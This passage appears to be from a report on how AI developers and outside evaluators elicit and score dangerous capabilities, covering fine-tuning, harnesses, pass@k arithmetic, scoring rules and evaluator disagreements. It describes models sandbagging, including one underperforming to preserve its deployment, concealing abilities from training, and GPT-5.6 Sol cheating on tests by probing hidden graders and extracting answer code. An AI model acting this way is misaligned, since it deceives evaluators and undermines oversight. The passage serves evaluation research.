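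Training made little difference to the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and on the cyber ranges no version of the model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches, which a few more weeks of hacking practice might not fix. The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's solutions and having the model choose among its own possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker looking for flaws in downloaded code might make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live system would risk being noticed.

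The retrained model scored below o3 on almost every test. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the model did not reach its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Testing the retrained model gives much better evidence than testing only the released one, because it covers what a well-funded attacker could do with the weights. But the conclusion depends on OpenAI's earlier, unexplained judgment that o3 was below High. Wallace and colleagues also used simple harnesses and fairly small training sets, and warn that they may have underestimated the model's full ability.

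Fine-tuning may also help when a model underperforms on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to identify those two without the password. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, and it wrongly flagged all three models that had not been trained to underperform.

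The blue team then got permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Training them to stop refusing didn't work, and neither did demonstrations from tasks on which they weren't underperforming. The single demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding a capability. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

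If one example makes a model much better at a dangerous task, a developer can't rely on the original score to rule out the capability, whatever caused the improvement. Taylor and colleagues trained their model to underperform, used a single older base model and chose tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to a model that underperforms without such training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a further weakness of reinforcement learning, which can only reward what a model tries. A model that recognises the exercise could therefore conceal its abilities throughout.

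Fine-tuning can also overstate danger, because with enough examples a developer may teach the model a skill it didn't have. The higher score is the relevant one if attackers could do the same training, but not if nobody outside the company can retrain the model, since attackers would then never have the version that was tested.

### When elicitation can set an upper bound

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer asks when a developer can say that a model will do no better in use than it did in testing. The answer depends on whether the danger comes from people using the model or from the model itself.

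Human-bounding elicitation estimates what a human attacker could get a model to do. The developer has a team stand in for the attackers, and the estimate holds if the team is at least as capable as they are. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. As outside researchers publish better techniques, the team can adopt them and repeat the tests. This works only while the developer controls the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, the team would have to stand in for everyone who might ever improve the model, and Clymer doubts any developer could do that.

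Developers therefore have to say which attackers they have in mind. AISI says its elicitation experiments help it relate a model's capabilities to the skills, knowledge and resources of different kinds of attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 75% for committing to match its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models, but called for detail on what resources the company assumed those actors had. If a company assumes the attacker is a lone novice, its tests don't cover a criminal group that can hire programmers.

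Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what a model might do if something in ordinary use, even without an attacker, triggers abilities that it didn't show in testing. For example, a model might do badly in a test of whether it can evade monitoring, but then evade monitoring when used inside the company.

To rely on prompting to draw out a model's capabilities, a developer would first have to list the reasons the model might underperform, such as reluctance to do harm, a habit of imitating people, or sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). It would then have to show that training a version of the model to be purely helpful removes most of them. This training could plausibly remove reluctance to do harm, which would probably show up on many tasks during the training. Sandbagging is harder to remove because the model might do it on only a few important tasks. The developer would need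 separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, for instance by showing that it can't work out how to sandbag or that its scores follow the trend of earlier models.

Clymer thought models at the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way, in which case prompting a helpful version would be enough. That is harder to assume today because Apollo found that Muse Spark deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment.

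A developer that relies on fine-tuning has to show that a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, that the training penalises underperformance, and that the penalty removes it. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and holds back the other five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is one of those held back, the training has no sandbagging to penalise. Taylor and colleagues saw something similar when demonstrations from other tasks failed to restore performance.

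The penalty may also be missing when a model can do better than people can demonstrate or recognise. Clymer notes that in one set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so the best strategy for a model may differ from a person's. A model may also notice that it didn't write the human demonstrations. It may then imitate them during training but go back to underperforming when it produces its own text.

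### Sorting the failures

No developer can try every prompt, tool and harness. METR has proposed a way to estimate what moderate further effort would achieve without making all of that effort. The tester splits the tasks into a development set, for improving the elicitation, and a test set, for measuring the result, so that the tester doesn't tune the harness to the tasks that decide the score.

The tester first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, if the developer hasn't already, and gives it the best available harness. The tester then runs the model on the development set, reads the failed attempts and works on the most important causes of failure. METR treats failures differently depending on how easily someone else could fix them.

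A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot it, and it should recur in the same form. Examples include refusals, a harness that cuts off the instructions, and a model that submits its answer without checking it when most of its budget is left. Testers should correct all of these, even when they first appear on the test set, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success.

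Real failures have no obvious remedy, such as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept or loses track of earlier information. The tester should try to reduce these on the development set but leave any that remain on the test set uncorrected. Trade-offs are an intermediate case, where a fix for one kind of task would cause problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. The tester can either correct these failures on the test set too, or find a reasonable general fix during development and accept the remaining failures.

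The method leaves a lot to the tester's judgement, and a developer could keep the score low by counting fixable failures as real ones. METR therefore wants a written explanation of every failed test run, which a third party can compare with the transcripts. It also lists warning signs. If a model often fails easy tasks, the elicitation is probably poor. If the score falls after the tester excludes or reruns attempts, the tester may be gaming the result. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the harness suits only the development tasks.

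METR also suggests trying the procedure on a model with a hidden password, like those in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, to see whether the procedure recovers an ability the tester knows is there. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that failures divide neatly into these types. But the central step, reading the failed attempts, has proved useful. OpenAI found the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 harness by examining GPT-5.6 Sol's games.

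At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance and don't expect another team to find one. METR recommends having another team try afterwards to check this.

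## Attempts, budgets and scoring: how the result is counted

Even with the right version of the model and a good harness, a tester still has to turn the transcripts into a score. If a model breaks into a practice server in one attempt out of twenty, the developer can report a 5% success rate or report that the model can break into the server. Both are true, but the first makes the model sound much safer.

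### One attempt or many

Suppose a model has probability *p* of completing a task in a single attempt. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if its attempts are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

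The formula works for a single task, but applying it to an average over many tasks can give a very wrong estimate. Suppose a model averages 5% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance on every task, fifty attempts at each would solve about 92 of them. If it always solves the same five and never solves the rest, fifty attempts would still solve only five. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real models fall somewhere in between. A developer that wants to know pass@50 has to run many attempts at each task, and readers can't work it out unless the developer publishes the results for each task.

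Time horizons also measure success on a single attempt. METR runs a model six times on each task, but only to estimate how often one attempt succeeds. Someone who can run the model repeatedly could often get it to complete longer tasks.

Whether an attacker can keep trying depends mostly on what happens after a failure. An attacker can fail repeatedly against downloaded software with little consequence, but one clumsy attempt on a live network may get them locked out. In biology, a failed attempt can use up weeks of laboratory work, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had only eight weeks in total. A single-attempt score is more relevant for live networks and biology.

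The case for counting many attempts is probably clearest for AI research. The developer's own staff are best placed to use a model for this work, and they can run the model hundreds of times and keep the best result. Yet in mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to give ten.

### Google's rescored research test

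Google DeepMind changed how it counted attempts on its only test of AI research, and the score rose almost fivefold. The test was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning challenges that each take a skilled person several hours. In one, the AI has to speed up a training script without changing the model that the script produces. A score of 0 means the AI did not improve on a weak starting solution, and 1 means it matched a good solution written by a person.

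Google first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 0.15. In May 2025 it recalculated the same model's score with METR's method, which gives credit for the best of several runs. The new average was 0.73, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

According to Google's fuller account of the method, the model had 32 hours in total, divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google repeatedly drew random samples of these runs and took the best score in each sample. For one challenge, in which the model can't see its own score, Google averaged all the runs instead, because the model couldn't tell which of its solutions was the best one to submit.

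Google corrected the number in the card but left the surrounding argument unchanged. It still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. It also ruled out that the model had reached the company's threshold for accelerating AI research, arguing that the model's "poor median performance" showed it probably lacked the necessary abilities. A median is a poor guide to what researchers could get from a model if they can discard bad runs.

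The verdict may still have been right. People also score higher when only their best attempt counts, and the corrected card still placed the model some distance behind human experts. Google later gave a better reason, which was that it had set its alert threshold above human performance. RE-Bench tasks are short and need little background knowledge, so Google expected AI systems to match people on them well before they could do real research. It described the threshold as a specific average score but didn't give the figure.

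Google was already scoring hacking tests more generously. It counted a challenge as solved if any of the model's attempts found the hidden text, and it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50 attempts at some challenges. Comparing the original hacking and research scores therefore meant comparing the model's best work in one field with its typical work in the other.

### Token budgets and the cost of a success

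A tester can also give the model longer attempts. When UK AISI raised the budget on its cyber ranges from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the 100-million-token score was a lower bound.

One attempt with 100 million tokens can give a different result from ten attempts with 10 million each. In a long attempt, the model can build on what it has already found, such as a password or a map of the network. In ten short attempts, it starts again each time, but an early mistake ruins only one of them. A developer that reports pass@10 with a small budget per attempt may therefore miss attacks that the model could complete only in one long attempt.

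OpenAI recommends that testers consider the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*. Suppose an attempt with a small budget costs $500 and succeeds 2% of the time. A success then costs $25,000 on average. If a budget ten times as large raised the success rate to 40%, each attempt would cost $5,000 but a success would cost only $12,500. (These figures are invented, but they show how a larger budget can make an attack cheaper.)

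Readers can compare an average cost of $25,000 per success with an attacker's means, whereas a 2% success rate just looks like failure. A criminal group expecting a large ransom could easily afford that sum, but a bored teenager probably couldn't. The actual cost depends a good deal on luck, since someone who paid for 50 attempts at 2% would still have a 36% chance of getting nothing. The average also leaves out the cost of checking the model's work and the risk of getting caught. Computing gets cheaper, so a developer that rules out an attack because of its cost should repeat the calculation later.

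Budgets can also be too large. OpenAI warns that tests of safeguards can overstate how likely or severe an attack is if the testers have far more resources than the attackers they represent. The developer should therefore base the budget on the threat model and publish the score at several budgets up to that level. If the score levels off as the budget grows, more tokens probably wouldn't help with that harness. A simpler way to check whether the budget was too small is to count the failed attempts that ended because the model ran out of tokens or time. After each set of runs, METR checks whether its budget was sufficient.

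### When the model cheats

Some attempts are neither clear successes nor clear failures. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task doesn't allow. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

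METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400 hours). The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the roughly 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

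METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The first estimate's confidence interval excludes both of the others, even though its moderate value and fairly narrow interval make it look the most credible. Such an interval accounts for the limited number of tasks and runs but not for uncertainty about the scoring rule, which mattered far more here.

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a task six times. It solves the task twice and fails once without cheating, then cheats in the other three runs. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards those runs and 83% if cheating counts as success. The tester wants to know how often the model would have solved the task without cheating, which could be anywhere from 33% to 83% because nobody saw what it would have done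 in the three runs where it cheated.

Counting cheating as failure can therefore hide ability. A model that finds the answer key in the first minute may also have been able to do the work without it. A more capable model may find more answer keys, so its measured time horizon could fall even as its abilities improve. The cheating itself can be evidence of a dangerous capability, since getting hold of hidden source code is a hacking skill.

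Counting a shortcut as a success can overstate the model's ability. A model that reads the expected answer to a week-long programming task has shown that it can find a file, which is little evidence that it could do a week of programming. The shortcut usually exists only because the task is a test. Discarding the runs that used shortcuts works only if the remaining runs are representative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

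The rule on cheating made less difference for the earlier GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated its horizon at roughly 13 hours, then at about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. The estimate changed by a factor of about two, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These corrections also depend on catching the cheating. METR flags suspicious runs by hand, with language models and with keyword searches, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. Missed cheating inflates the result, particularly when the tester counts only the best of many runs, because one undetected cheat can then set the score. Because of this risk, Google checked that the best-performing run on RE-Bench had used a plausible approach. It used AI to look for obvious cheating and found none.

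A developer can reduce the uncertainty by closing the loophole and running the task again, or by stating the rules more clearly, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. If neither works, the developer should publish the score under each scoring rule. METR's usual rule produces the lowest score, but the highest matters most for a claim that rules out a dangerous capability, because that claim is safe only if it would still hold had the model been able to do all the work it avoided.

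METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but it means the time-horizon test contributed very little to the conclusion.

### Ten failures in a row

A score of zero is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than it appears to be. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 26%, the solution of (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05.

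A model with a 26% success rate would be very useful to someone who can keep trying, because by the same arithmetic it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten further attempts. So a developer could report 0 out of 10 for a model that an attacker could get to succeed in an afternoon. That result would be unlucky, but a developer that runs many tests on many models should expect it to happen sometimes.

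To bring the upper bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 failures and no successes. The number grows quickly if the attacker gets many attempts. To be 95% confident that someone with 50 attempts has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, the developer would need about 1,420 failures in a row, or roughly 28 for every attempt the attacker gets. At $500 each, that would cost about $710,000 for a single task.

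Few developers will spend that much on every task, so they need to get more information from each failure. One way is to record how far the model got. If an attack has 30 steps, ten attempts that all stopped at the second step are much more reassuring than ten that stopped at the twenty-ninth, although both count as 0 out of 10. Developers can also test easier versions of the task, where successes are common enough to measure, and see how quickly the success rate falls as the difficulty increases.

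Published intervals often leave out some of the uncertainty too. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals for models' horizons by 14%, which is much smaller than the effect of the cheating rule on GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

### OpenAI's 2024 uplift study

The choice of statistical test can also make a result look safer. An early, much-discussed example comes from OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information for making a biological weapon. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study now matters mainly for its method.

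OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Specialists who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participants found it.

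Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

OpenAI had tested each measure separately for each task and group, then applied a Bonferroni correction. At the usual 5% level, a test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real effect. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so two or three false alarms would be expected if there were no real effects. The correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, each result had to reach a level of 0.1%. This reduces the risk of false alarms, but it also makes real effects much harder to detect.

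In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have done this, because the correction suits researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and this study had an obvious one, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably unintentional but had led OpenAI to under-report the risk.

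Marcus is right about the main test, provided accuracy was the outcome OpenAI cared about most. Some of the other arguments are weaker. Marcus notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance if each task were a separate coin flip. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to have slightly better biologists could have come out ahead on every one. Marcus also points to the formulation task, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. With groups that small, chance alone would put at least four of the five high scorers in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. Picking the most striking task after seeing the results is also the kind of search the correction is meant to guard against.

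The study was too small to reliably detect an increase from 4% to 16% in the share of experts who reached that score. If GPT-4 really did cause that increase, OpenAI would have needed roughly 75 experts in each group, rather than the 25 it had, for an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% level, even without a correction. OpenAI wrote that the study could detect only very large effects, and that false negatives may be much worse than false positives when testing for danger.

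Other parts of the design could have made the measured uplift too low or too high. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools. The experts used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, but the students used the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, which may help explain their smaller gain. But Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even a mild uplift might be an overstatement, because the study measured access to information and nobody had to make anything.

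An ordinary significance test assumes that the model makes no difference unless there is strong evidence that it does. A small study will therefore tend to find no significant effect, even if the model is dangerous. To rule out a dangerous uplift, a developer would have to start by assuming that there is one. It would name the smallest uplift it considers dangerous, run the study, and claim to have ruled it out only if the whole confidence interval lay below that level. OpenAI couldn't have done this in 2024 because, as it said, nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, since its confidence interval extended to a ratio of 2.62.

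## When outside evaluators reached a different result

METR scored the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.51 on four research engineering tasks, while Anthropic scored it at 0.21 on the same tasks. The tasks came from RE-Bench, which Google later used to test Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong human solution.

Anthropic ran the test in early 2025 to compare that model with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 0.24. It called the improvement very mild and within the noise, and judged the new model to be well below human performance. The older model's score differed by 0.30 between Anthropic and METR, about ten times the gap of about 0.03 that Anthropic found between the two models.

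Anthropic had modified the tasks and wrote in its system card that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. The card doesn't give METR's figure or explain which differences mattered. The gap could come from the changes to the tasks, from weaker prompts and tools, or from how each tester combined its runs.

The difference in how Anthropic and METR combined scores from several runs probably explains much of the gap between their results. *RE-Bench*, METR's paper on the benchmark by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compares models with people by taking the best of several runs, whereas Anthropic reported an average. In the paper, most of the models' solutions scored close to 0 and a few were very good. The choice between best and average matters most when scores are spread this way. Suppose a model scores 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 in the rest. Its average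 is 0.1, but the best of ten runs will score about 0.65 on average. When Google switched to METR's method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by more than the gap between Anthropic's and METR's results. So METR's higher figure doesn't show that Anthropic's prompts or tools were poor.

A test's result also depends on whether the tester scores the best version a model produces during a run or the last one. In one of Anthropic's own optimisation tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a program more than seven times as fast, compared with about four times for the reference solution. It then broke the working version and finished with a program slower than the original. Someone using the model for research would have kept the fast version.

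"Well below human performance" needs explaining too. METR's benchmark includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, and only 24% of those attempts reached a score of 1. The comparison also depends on how much time is allowed. In the original study, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts.

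A score of 0.51 would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion by itself, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved only 23% of a set of harder software repairs, below Anthropic's 50% threshold. But readers would have seen a model halfway to the expert solution instead of less than a quarter of the way. The benchmark has since become much less useful for telling strong models apart. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.97 in a pass/fail version that Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles from METR's logs, though that score isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

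### Meta's exploit tests and Project Naptime

Project Naptime's 2024 rerun of Meta's hacking tests is easier to interpret, because the outsiders repeated Meta's method before changing it. Meta's researchers had generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a security flaw, and asked models to write an input that exploited the flaw. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reported that none of the models did very well, and concluded that such models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

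The model received the whole program in one message and had to reply with only the answer. It couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or check whether its answer worked. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult, since people look for flaws by forming a guess, testing it and trying again. Their harness, Naptime, let the model write out its reasoning, browse the code, use a debugger and run Python, and it checked each answer automatically.

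They ran both set-ups with one attempt and with twenty, which allows a rough separation of the effect of the harness from the effect of repeated tries. These are their results for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected tasks, better crash detection) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

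On the buffer overflow test, most of the improvement came from the harness. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score only to 0.20. Every success in those attempts was partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however often the model tried.

The top score on the memory corruption test rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but part of that rise came from better measurement. Success on this test meant making a program crash, and Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects crashes more reliably. That alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt and a single attempt, from 0.16 to 0.32. They then found that many of the programs had an unintended, much easier solution, and when they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the corrected tasks, Naptime's advantage on a single attempt was small, 0.32 against 0.26 with Meta's prompt.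 The advantage grew with twenty attempts, which raised the Naptime score to 0.55 and the score with Meta's prompt only to 0.32.

Weaker models gained much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 on the buffer overflow test after twenty attempts with Naptime and 0.19 with Meta's prompt. Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.26 with Naptime, and up to 0.72 when the researchers told it in one added sentence that the program contained a flaw to exploit. They left that sentence out of the main comparison because Meta's prompt didn't have it, so here too a fair comparison understated what the model could do.

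I would be careful about using this case as evidence against Meta's safety verdicts on its own models, because Glazunov and Brand reported no results for Llama 3, the Meta model that had been among the best on the original test.

The rerun shows that Meta's method missed most of what a competitor's model could do, but only suggests that the method may have missed as much in Llama.

The higher scores did not lead to a very different view of the danger. Glazunov and Brand, who work for another of Meta's competitors, thought models still needed substantial progress before they would matter in a security researcher's daily work. The benchmark always contains a flaw, and the model always knows how to reach it, whereas much real research consists of working out where to look. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been right for early 2024, even though its scores couldn't support it. Meta has since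 moved to hacking challenges in which the model can act, and its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that a fuller test would also include malicious fine-tuning.

### 29% and 95% on the same hacking exercises

Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of Gemini 1.0 included InterCode-CTF, a set of exercises from a practice site for high-school students. The model solved 24 of 81, or 29%. An earlier Google report, *Gemini* (2023), described much the same pattern on other challenges. The strongest models solved entry-level ones, but all of them struggled when a task needed longer exploration and planning. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) summarises DeepMind's overall finding as minimal risk.

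That December, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported solving 81 of 85 exercises (95%). Their paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), concludes that earlier studies had not elicited models' full abilities.

Comparing 29% with 95% exaggerates the effect of better elicitation, because Palisade used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with o1-preview to plan, rather than Gemini 1.0. How much more DeepMind could have got out of its own model is still unknown. DeepMind's report, which Turtayev and colleagues cite, hints that more was possible, since it notes that the model often had the correct action among its options but didn't rank it first. Extra attempts can fix that kind of failure.

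Palisade's results for a single model are better evidence. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 exercises with the benchmark's original agent and one attempt, and 43 with ten attempts. It solved 79 with Palisade's improved agent and five attempts, when GPT-4o also did its own planning.

The improvements were ordinary. The original agent allowed ten actions per exercise, showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result to 500 characters. Models often found the answer but ran out of turns before submitting it. Palisade allowed 30 actions, kept the full history, installed more software and had the model write down its reasoning before each action. Writing down the reasoning helped most.

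Turtayev and colleagues also undid their changes one at a time. The model solved four fewer exercises when they went back to ten actions, three fewer when they removed the extra software, and eight fewer when they returned to the original way of reading its commands. None of these changes alone comes close to explaining the full improvement. Presumably the changes overlap, so a model without one can often still solve an exercise with the help of the others, and allowing five attempts per exercise would also hide some of the decline.

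The 95% result also has weaknesses. The model sometimes gave answers that belonged to other exercises, which suggests it had seen some of them in training. When the researchers told it to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven looked easy enough to guess. Excluding all nine would leave at least 72 of 76 solved, about the same rate, but partly remembered solutions might still have helped the model on the rest. The team also spent several weeks improving its agent on the same exercises it used for the final score, without holding any back.

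*Gemini 2.5* reports that DeepMind's later tests found a significant increase in how much the model could help with cyberattacks. DeepMind responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, though it still placed the model below its threshold.

### The three cases compared

| Case | First result | Outsiders' result | Same model? | Probable causes of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
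| RE-Bench, four tasks | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Yes | Counting of runs, perhaps also harness and modified tasks |
| Buffer overflow | 0.05 (Bhatt and colleagues) | 1.00 (Glazunov and Brand) | Yes | Tools, room to reason, number of attempts |
| InterCode-CTF | 29% (Google DeepMind) | 95% (Turtayev and colleagues) | No | Different models, more turns, written reasoning, number of attempts |

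The number of attempts probably contributed to the difference in all three cases. It is also the easiest cause to check, because a developer that has already run a model many times can recalculate the results from those runs.

The outside evaluators showed that the published scores were poor evidence that a model had not crossed its developer's threshold. None of them showed that a model had crossed it, though people who cite these cases sometimes confuse the two criticisms.

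Outside evaluators sometimes get lower scores than developers do. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about a third as high with the outside evaluator's standard harness as it did when OpenAI tested it later.

### Disagreement without a second score

Some of the more serious disagreements of 2026 involved no competing numbers, so a comparison of scores would miss them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected mainly to the staff survey and the reasoning based on it.

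In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the same model might commit sabotage, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. This fairly positive review makes METR's May verdict more credible, because it shows that METR doesn't object to everything Anthropic writes.

Outside reviews can quickly become outdated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and states that it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's customers and critics were already discussing that stronger model by the time of the review.

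With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR did produce numbers, but they depended so heavily on how it treated cheating that they couldn't confirm or contradict OpenAI's.

### When outsiders agree

Cases where outside evaluators agreed with the developer are easy to find but get less attention. OpenAI (2025) found no significant increase in safety risk from GPT-4.5 compared with existing models, and METR found no reason in its own tests to dispute that. In November 2025, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk, incremental improvement. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The estimate was in line with the trend.

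When an outside evaluator agrees with the developer, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort the evaluator was able to put in. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and six days with o1-preview. Improving Palisade's agent took weeks. If an evaluator with a week gets the same low score as the developer, both may have missed the same ability.

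The two results may also depend on some of the same information. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on assurances that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. These assurances make the test better, because METR could use what OpenAI had learned about its model. But they also make the two results less independent, because OpenAI could not share a technique it had never found.

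But METR didn't judge that model by a single score. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated research or through a model copying itself and operating on its own. So it only had to decide whether the new model was a modest step beyond GPT-5, which is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe.

### Outsiders who test old models

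Many academic evaluations test models well behind the best ones available, which limits their value as an independent check, even though universities have no models to sell. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of scholarly work for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluated language models. They used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the tested models with the strongest public model at the time of testing.

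The median paper was 10.45 points behind. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

That median relies partly on estimated dates, because only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the typical paper was still behind, but the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third as large. The estimated dates may have been too late, which would compare old tests with newer models, or researchers who report their dates may also choose models more carefully.

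Papers often gave too little detail to judge how well the models' capabilities had been elicited. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a reader could easily mistake a result from a small, old model without tools for a finding about AI as a whole.

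Modest handicaps can compound, so a tester could make nine defensible decisions and still end up with a very misleading score. If each decision preserves 90% of a model's performance, and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. Palisade's results showed that real choices interact, so this calculation doesn't estimate the actual loss.

The audit covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, so its figures may not apply to tests of dangerous capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, and they stress that a paper using an old model may still have reached the right conclusion. But their results undermine the idea that a low score from a university independently confirms a low score from a developer.

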